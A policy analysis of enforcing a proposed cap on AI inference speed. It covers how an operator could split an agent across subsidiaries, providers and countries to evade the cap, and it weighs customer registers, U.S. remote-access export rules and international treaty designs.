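| C | Subsidiary 3 | X | 7.5 × 10^19 | Inference | Subsidiaries 1, 2 and 4 |
| D | Subsidiary 4 | X | 7.5 × 10^19 | Inference | Subsidiaries 1, 2 and 3 |
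| D | Subsidiary 5 | X | 5 × 10^19 | Training | None |

Company X is using 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total. The agent accounts for 3 × 10^20 of that, which is three times the cap. If X had left the last column blank, the regulator would still see inference above the cap under one parent and could ask what it was. If X had also hidden the common parent, the register would show four customers that each complied with the law.

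Providers would need a common identifier to match customers, because subsidiaries have different names and people spell them differently. One possible model from finance is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies use when they trade derivatives. Its public database records a company's ultimate parent if the parent includes the company in its consolidated accounts. That would connect a listed company's subsidiaries but miss companies that one person controls through friends or paid nominees, so a register would also need verified individual owners.

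**Computation per time interval.** Providers would have to report computation over short intervals, because an agent that ran at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s for six hours a day would average 7.5 × 10^19 over the day and appear to comply. Hourly records would show the excess, and providers could also report the largest number of chips in use during each hour to catch shorter bursts. The amount of data would be manageable. If 1,000 customers qualified, each with one provider, the register would receive about 8.8 million hourly records a year, fewer than half the number of cash reports FinCEN received in 2023, and computers could add them up automatically.

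Reports would need to include the **workload type**, or a company that trains models, serves customers and runs simulations would constantly appear to break the cap. The customer would state the type, because providers can't easily verify what a customer does without looking at its data, as Egan and Heim acknowledge. A provider could compare the statement with how the chips behave, but nobody has tested whether that would expose an agent workload declared as a training run.

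Operators could have a duty to declare links between workloads, since sometimes only they know that two workloads belong together, most obviously when two unrelated companies share one agent. The declaration would have to turn the causal rule into a question that a compliance officer can answer, such as whether results from this workload go to an AI workload elsewhere without a person substantially rewriting them. Many honest companies would have to say yes, because their agents use other companies' models all day. A minimum size for both workloads would keep the declarations manageable. A false answer would be an offence in itself, and prosecutors could prove it more easily than an intention to evade the cap.

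The November 2026 rule suggests a way to handle customers who do not answer a provider's questions. If a provider had to treat a missing answer as a warning sign and stop supplying the customer until it resolved the matter, the customer would gain little by refusing to reply.

### Records for smaller shares

A register that started at 10^18 FLOP/s would not include any of the 301 shares, because each is smaller than that. Egan and Heim's idea of an early warning would help a little. The operator would need 601 shares to avoid records that started at 50% of the threshold, and 400 if they started at the 2026 rule's level.

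It would be better to add up each customer's use across all providers before applying the threshold, but then providers would have to submit records on much smaller customers. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which could limit how much customer data this exposes. Two companies encrypt their customer lists and compare them, revealing only the entries they have in common. If provider A has 50 large customers, provider B has 60 and two appear on both lists, each learns about those two and nothing about the other's remaining customers.

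The technique still depends on the common identifier, because encrypted versions of two different company names do not match. Its basic form only finds shared customers and does not add up their computing. With hundreds of providers, a central register that encrypts names and decrypts them only when a customer's total exceeds the threshold would probably be simpler than comparing lists in pairs.

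Resellers would have to submit a record for each of their own customers. The 2024 proposal is a precedent, since it would require American providers to impose identity checks on foreign resellers. A register could extend that requirement to domestic resellers and cover speed as well as identity.

### The model developer as a second counting point

An operator that uses hosted models may buy the same model from several sellers. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Each seller counts only the tokens that pass through its own service. If the sellers gave Anthropic the same identifier for each customer and an hourly token count, it could add up a customer's use of Claude across all of them.

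The developer also knows how much computation its model needs per token. The clouds could send the developer token counts, and the developer could convert them to a speed in FLOP/s for the regulator, so neither the clouds nor the public would need to know how the model works. The developer could also use different computation figures for cached, input and output tokens, which a regulator working from a customer's bill could do only roughly.

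Developers probably can't do this today. Amazon tells customers of its Bedrock service that model developers have no access to their prompts or the model's answers. A developer normally receives some record of sales, since it earns money from them, but the record need not name the customers. Anthropic discovered distillation traffic that ran partly through cloud platforms, which suggests that a developer and its resellers can cooperate when they suspect abuse. Routine reporting would need new contracts or a law.

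The method has large gaps. Nobody would count the use of a model whose parameters are free to download, because anyone can run it without telling the developer. An operator can also split a workload between Claude and an OpenAI model, so that each developer counts only part of it. Above all, the operators most able to exceed a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s are AI developers running their own models, and they would be counting their own usage.

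Hosted models are an unlikely route at that scale anyway because of their cost. At the earlier base case of 490 billion FLOP of chip capacity per token, an agent running at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s would use about 610 million tokens a second. At $5 per million tokens, that costs about $11 million an hour, against $830,000 to rent the chips. A model that needed more computation per token would reach the cap with fewer tokens, but each token would probably cost more too. If the cap were a hundred times lower, the hosted model would cost about $110,000 an hour, and counting by the developer would be much more useful.

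### Objections on privacy, cost and trade secrets

Cloud companies have strongly opposed identity rules. In comments on the 2024 proposal, i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" that it would harm businesses, internet users who value their privacy, and ultimately American national security. Earlier commenters had asked the department to make any checks consistent with European and Californian privacy law.

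The objection is strong against the 2024 proposal, which would have collected names, telephone numbers and internet addresses from every foreign customer, however small. It is weaker against a register of customers that rent around 1,000 H100s, because almost all of them would be companies. Egan and Heim also point out that these companies have already given their owners' details to their banks, and that a provider can calculate how much computation a customer used from its bills, without reading any code or data. Under their list, cloud companies would still hold the home addresses and birth dates of many executives, which hackers might find. A register could instead hold a verified identity number and leave the documents with whoever checked them.

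Some commenters told the department that restrictions would push foreign customers towards providers based outside the United States. Egan and Heim share this worry and recommend that the United States persuade other countries to adopt the same checks.

Administrative costs could be high if regulators copied banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with rules against financial crime in 2022, and that FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million. They expect a scheme for computing to cost far less because it would involve few providers and customers. A reporting threshold for inference could raise the number of providers to a few hundred, some of them small. But even one customer at that threshold pays about $24 million a year in rent, so a $200,000 compliance officer would cost less than 1% of the revenue from that account.

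Other commenters thought the checks would not work, because determined hackers know how to avoid them. That is a good argument against relying on an email address and a credit card, but an operator that needs thousands of scarce chips has to negotiate contracts and make very large payments, which gives a provider more to check. Providers also need an incentive to carry out the checks. Egan and Heim warn that a new regulator would know much less about the technology than the companies it supervised, and might not notice when a provider ignored the rules. They recommend rewards for whistleblowers and substantial fines, partly because American banks widely ignored cash reporting rules until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

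Protecting trade secrets is the hardest problem for a register that records speed. Hourly figures could show competitors when a company is preparing a new model, how quickly its products are gaining users and which providers it depends on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run clouds and also develop AI, so if providers exchanged this information directly, these three companies would get data on their rivals. If providers reported only to a public body, as banks do, the risk would be much smaller, although officials could still leak the data or lose it to hackers.

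The conversion from tokens to FLOP is also sensitive because anyone who learned that a model used 98 billion FLOP per token could work out that it had about 49 billion active parameters. A developer could keep its FLOP-per-token figure private from competitors by reporting only the total speed for each customer. The regulator would still need to be able to audit the conversion, since a developer that used half the true figure could run twice as many agents under the cap.

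## Countries without caps and the reach of national rules

A register of large customers would contain only what a government could make providers report. An operator that ran part of an agent abroad could therefore appear fully compliant in the regulator's records. *Keep the Future Human* makes the jurisdictions that host AI systems responsible for imposing caps, and Aguirre concedes that moving can defeat a local ban. But a state may also have authority beyond its border over the company that runs the agent, the company that owns the machines, or the chips.

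### One agent in three countries

Suppose the United States adopted the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, but Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did not. An American company runs one agent at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, with 8 × 10^19 in Virginia and 1.1 × 10^20 in each of the other two countries. An American cloud company owns the Malaysian machines, and an Emirati company owns those in Abu Dhabi. All three sites use Nvidia chips. The operator developed the model itself, and the agent writes software for customers in the United States.

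The foreign shares don't have to stay below the cap, so the operator could also run the whole agent in one country without a cap. The operator would split the work mainly because chips are scarce. Each foreign share needs about 111,000 H100s and roughly 100 megawatts of power.

| Basis for American authority | Shares it would cover | How the operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Virginia | Move more of the work abroad |
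| Nationality of the provider | Virginia and Malaysia | Rent only from foreign companies |
| Nationality of the operator | All three | Move the parent company abroad, or pay an independent foreign firm to run a share |
| Nationality of the model's developer | All three | Use a foreign model that anyone can download |
| Origin of the chips | All three | Rent Chinese-made chips |
| Place where the agent acts | All three | Serve only foreign customers |

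A state's power to make rules extends further than its power to enforce them. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but it left states wide freedom to make laws about conduct abroad. Congress could therefore outlaw the whole agent, but American inspectors could not enter the Malaysian data centre unless Malaysia agreed. Congress would also have to make clear that the cap applied abroad, because American courts presume that statutes cover only domestic conduct.

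A cap based on location would cover only machines on American soil. If officials measured cluster speed, they would find a system in Virginia running at 80% of the limit. Location is the narrowest basis for a cap, but the easiest to enforce, because the machines, records and staff are all within reach of American courts.

**Nationality of the operator.** A government can normally regulate its own companies wherever they act. Since 2012, for example, American companies have been liable when foreign firms they own or control trade with Iran. The causal-graph rule, which makes an operator answer for the shares of its workload run abroad, is therefore on firmer legal ground when the operator is domestic. The government can also fine the parent company or seize its property without Malaysia's help. It still has to learn that the foreign shares of the workload exist, most likely from the operator's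 invoices, contracts and employees.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, wherever they store it. A similar rule could require an American cloud company to report its Malaysian customers. An Emirati company would have no such duty, so large customers would have a reason to prefer it.

A developer that rents out access to its model can limit customers by contract, but one that publishes the model's parameters has little control over who runs it. In January 2025, the United States created an export control on the parameters of some advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally withdrew that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The operator could therefore send a copy of its own model to Abu Dhabi without a licence under that control.

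American export rules can still apply to a chip after it is sold. The first step proposed in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human is a pause on training runs above 10^27 FLOP for companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Read literally, the last category would cover few companies, because most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Export rules are broader because they also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

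The EU AI Act applies to some foreign companies when people in the EU use their system's output. Aguirre notes that the EU's enforcement against American firms is weak. Evidence of a violation would also be hard to get because the buyer of a finished program can't tell how fast the system that wrote it was running.

An operator that avoided all six bases would be a foreign company running a foreign model on Chinese chips for foreign customers. The United States could then act only by pressuring another government.

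### Where the computing power is

Public counts of AI computing power are incomplete. The best-known one, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese systems are particularly hard to count. As of March 2025, 75% of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15% was in China. Companies owned about 80% of the sample's computing power.

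Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If the 2025 shares still held, about 1.5 million of them would be outside the United States and China, enough for about 15 systems at the full cap. If China also had no cap, the total in uncapped countries would be about 3.75 million, enough for about 37 systems. Both figures overstate what an operator could rent, because AI companies book much of the capacity years ahead.

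Ownership of AI data centres is more concentrated than their location. Oxford University researchers found in 2025 that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. A rule based on the provider's nationality would therefore cover much of the capacity that a territorial rule would miss, unless the large American companies moved the contracts to foreign partners.

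Sales figures are a poor guide to where servers are located. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, JPMorgan found that the share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore billing addresses rose from 8% to 22% after the American export controls took effect, but the servers could have gone elsewhere. Nvidia stopped publishing the figures in July 2025.

A few places could host a share of 100 megawatts:

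- **The UAE.** OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1,000-megawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At the earlier estimate of about 10^20 FLOP/s for every 100 megawatts, that first phase alone could run at twice the cap.
- **Malaysia.** The state of Johor, next to Singapore, has several hundred megawatts of data centres, though only some of them house AI chips.
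- **Norway.** In July 2025, developers announced a site near Narvik that was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.
- **China.** It has the second-largest capacity, but an American company would find it hard to run its best model there, politically and legally.

The UAE and Malaysia depend on American chips, so Washington could refuse to let them expand. Norway might well join a cap that its allies supported. China has its own chipmakers, which makes it the hardest of the four to influence.

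### Renting restricted chips in third countries

Export controls on chips are the closest real-world test of what happens when one country restricts computing power and others don't. Since 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded partly by renting those chips in other countries.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the legal gap to October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred shipments of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The bureau did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented time on. Over the same period, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Data centres there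 sold computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China.

Reuters reported in 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000, through an intermediary, for access to A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, rented about 300 Nvidia servers and trained an AI model there. Their company first signed the contract through a Singapore subsidiary and later used a new Malaysian company with local citizens as directors, so a provider that checked only the name and nationality on the account would have found a local customer. Monitoring internet traffic would not have detected the training data, because the engineers carried it on the hard drives.

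The Wall Street Journal also reported that INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre owned by an Indonesian telecoms company. That many chips fill 32 GB200 racks and run at about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is five times Aguirre's reporting threshold but 5% of the cap. Every documented deal of this kind is much smaller than a share in the worked case, so it is unclear whether anyone could rent 100,000 chips abroad without attracting attention.

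Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police visited the company together, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia are looking into whether servers or chips sent through Malaysia went on to other countries. The American agencies were still investigating in November 2026.

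Whether the rentals are legal is disputed. According to the National Law Review, the bureau now holds that its 2023 rule already banned them. Several lawmakers appear to disagree. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a bill on remote access in December 2025, McCormick's office wrote that existing export control law did not explicitly address such access (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Many companies relied on the bureau's earlier advice that selling computing capacity was not an export.

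The settled part of the law was narrow, as guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security in May 2026 shows. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by buying them through a subsidiary in Malaysia. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that genuine data centre operators otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

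The episode is good evidence that companies move computation to the nearest place where it appears legal and that governments take years to respond. Thirty-seven months passed between the 2023 rule and the rule that explicitly covers rentals. The episode is weaker evidence about evasion, because Chinese companies that thought renting was lawful had less reason to hide it. They also had no lawful way to buy the best chips, while an American operator under a cap could still run up to 10^20 FLOP/s at home and might not think exceeding the cap worth the risk.

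### American law on remote access in late 2026

The November 2026 rule, with its threshold of about 760 H100s and its checks on customers' owners, closes much of this gap for China. Its most useful feature for a future cap is that it applies to chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts using such chips to serve a restricted customer above the threshold, the company making the change needs the bureau's permission, according to National Law Review. Exporters must also warn their buyers of this requirement. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already serving these customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

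The rule covers service to companies from 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) points out an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, but anyone who uses the exception must report it to the bureau. A Chinese operator could describe an agent as a recommender system to qualify, which would be another reason to check a customer's description of its work against measurements from the chips.

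Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia. Holland & Knight also lists the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. Most summaries of the rule leave out the UAE, probably because it belongs to one of several groups of countries for which, Morrison Foerster reports, the rule restores older licence requirements.

In the worked case, the American cloud company could ship chips to Malaysia without a licence because its headquarters are in the United States. The Emirati company would need a licence unless it had prior approval. The bureau could probably use that licence to impose a cap by barring the buyer from running any system above 10^20 FLOP/s. But the Emirati company would know only about its own share of a system, so the licence would also have to require the company to ask customers what they were running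 elsewhere.

The Vanguard USA reports that the US Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them or add organisations to the Entity List, which limits their access to American technology. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres there would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. These figures would show how much computing power a site had, but not who was using it.

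WilmerHale notes that the doubts about the bureau's authority are greater for data centres abroad, because the rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide as well as the chips. The firm also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, because the bureau's announcement said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027.

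The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. NDTV Profit reported that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

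The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The use counts only if the Commerce Secretary decides that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition depends on whether the customer is foreign, not on where the chips are, so it could cover a Chinese company renting machines in Virginia, which the November rule appears to miss. It would not cover the American operator in the worked case.

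A bill introduced in June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would legally protect a provider that reported a suspected split agent, but it would not require a report from a provider that preferred to keep the revenue.

Nvidia will no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese firms, NDTV Profit reports. Because this limit is a proportion, larger providers can rent more chips to those firms. A data centre company with 200,000 chips could still rent them 100,000, roughly enough to run one system at the full cap.

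While restricting rentals, Washington also made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for these licences with case-by-case review. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of those to US customers, and the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. These sales would put more computing power in a country that might not adopt an inference cap, and American officials would depend on the Chinese buyer's checks to know who was using it.

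### Three international designs

An operator can exploit gaps between national laws only while some capable country stays outside the international system. That system therefore has to account for countries that refuse to join, and it has to cover running AI models as well as training them.

#### Aguirre's agency

*Keep the Future Human* proposes that the United States first pause the largest training runs, though it might lift the pause if other countries did not follow. The United States, China and any other countries that manufacture advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency. Owners would report their hardware's computation to their own government and the agency, and later the chips would also report directly to the agency. Limits agreed with the agency would become law in each member country.

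If Malaysia and the UAE joined, the agency would get reliable totals for all three sites. It would still need the customer's name to add up one customer's use across them, because the proposed reports cover the computation on each owner's hardware. If the two countries stayed out, members would stop sending them high-end hardware. The proposal might also cover advanced chips already there, because Aguirre's remote governor could withhold their permission to compute. He suggests that each permission could require signatures from several governors, so governments could share control instead of leaving it to one company. But chips without the necessary software would keep running, and a non-member would have a strong reason not to install it.

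#### The coalition agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, proposes stricter rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitored those above 10^22 and restricted research that could lead to superintelligence. Clusters outside monitored facilities would be limited to 16 H100-equivalents. The threshold in the American rule on remote access is about 47 times that limit, based on the draft's figure of 15,824 for the total processing performance of one H100.

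Without supervision, non-members could not lawfully own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and the coalition would use export controls to deny them the hardware. If that failed, members could turn to diplomatic pressure, sanctions and unspecified stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project. Every member would also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable steps by others against development in non-member states. To show why such pressure matters, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates concern the development of new models, and countries that only host rented machines would matter much sooner for an inference cap.

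The agreement would not limit how fast anyone runs an existing model. Inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models, which would be lawful, or training new ones. In the worked case, they would visit three monitored data centres, confirm that each was running a finished model and approve all three. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if running a model could cause catastrophe, governments would have to control inference too, and that this "would require more invasive measures". They do not design those measures, but their inspectors would know where the chips were, which is a large part of what a regulator would need.

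The main objection is political. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that their plan would make the United States lose its lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They propose starting in stages, with transparency and confidence-building measures first. Those early stages could include reports on large inference workloads, though their published framework concentrates on training.

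#### Verification between states

A treaty also needs a way for each side to check that the other is complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on computation in data centres as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. These rules cover both developing and deploying AI, so they would include inference.

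One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. Member countries would also build a data centre that all of them had checked, where software could test confidential records without showing them to anyone. This might work well for detecting an agent split across countries. Each country could submit encrypted records of its large customers, and the shared facility could reveal only the operators whose combined speed exceeded the cap. Matching the records would still depend on a common identifier for each customer.

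Harack and colleagues deliberately assume verification will be difficult. For example, they suppose developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so monitoring has to cover small sites as well. That assumption suits an inference cap, since splitting a running agent across sites reduces efficiency even less.

They define verification as something members do to each other, and a non-member has no duty to cooperate. A government can still watch a non-member from outside, using satellite images and intelligence. These methods show the broad scale of a country's data centres and power supply but reveal little about the computations inside. A government that relied on them to enforce a cap could detect that the UAE had enough power to run a large share of an agent, but not whose agent it was.

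| Design | Countries that stay out | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | Members restrict their access to high-end chips | Capped at 10^20 FLOP/s, with reports from hardware owners and later from chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Members deny them AI chips, then apply sanctions or stronger measures | Allowed for existing models, without a speed limit |
| Harack and colleagues | Members can only observe them from outside | Rules could become verifiable after about five years of work |

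### Laws that stop reports crossing borders

Even a cooperative government may be unable to pass on what its cloud companies know. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's or agency's demand for personal data can be recognised only if it is based on an international agreement, unless another legal ground for the transfer exists. A report on a customer would contain personal data if it named directors or beneficial owners. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from gaining unlawful access to non-personal data in the EU. It is less clear whether that duty covers a provider's own billing records.

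China's Data Security Law of 2021 is stricter. It forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An American company running part of its workload in Shanghai might have to choose between breaking a Chinese law and breaking an American reporting rule. Harack and colleagues describe a related conflict between governments, which may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

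Governments usually get past these barriers by making a formal request under a mutual legal assistance treaty. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. An agent running at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s would perform about 8 × 10^27 operations in that time, eight times Aguirre's limit on total computation. The CLOUD Act allows faster direct requests between countries that sign an agreement, but those agreements cover investigations of serious crimes, not routine monthly or hourly reports.

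Tax authorities have a system for sharing information that is closer to what a cap would need. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks identify customers who are tax residents of another country and report their accounts to the local tax authority, which automatically sends the information to the customers' home countries. More than 100 jurisdictions take part, and many changed their bank secrecy laws to join. The United States does not take part, although it receives similar information under its own law. Reports go out once a year, which would be far too slow for capping an agent's inference, and the system depends on requiring customers to declare their tax residence.

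A government could avoid most of these obstacles by requiring the operator, rather than the foreign provider, to report. An American company already has its own invoices from Malaysia and Abu Dhabi, so it would not need either country's permission to add up the chips it rented, though secrecy terms in its contracts might limit what it could report. The United States could punish a false report at home. But a dishonest operator would leave out the foreign shares, and officials would need a foreign record to prove it.

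### The US–China dialogue

A cap covering the two largest holders of AI computing power would need agreement between Washington and Beijing. Axios reports that the United States announced in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The Korea Times reports that Trump left for Asia on 16 November, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year. The bureau issued its rule on remote access the same day.

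Neither a dialogue nor an incident channel commits either country to limit computation. If one government found part of a dangerous agent running on the other's territory, it could still use a channel to ask the other to stop the machines without waiting for a treaty request. But the channel would carry warnings about incidents that someone had already noticed, so it would not help officials find the parts of a split agent. Regularly exchanging figures on large AI data centres would go further, and would fit the confidence-building stage that Scher and colleagues propose. To do this, both governments would have to collect information from their own cloud companies that neither now has in full.
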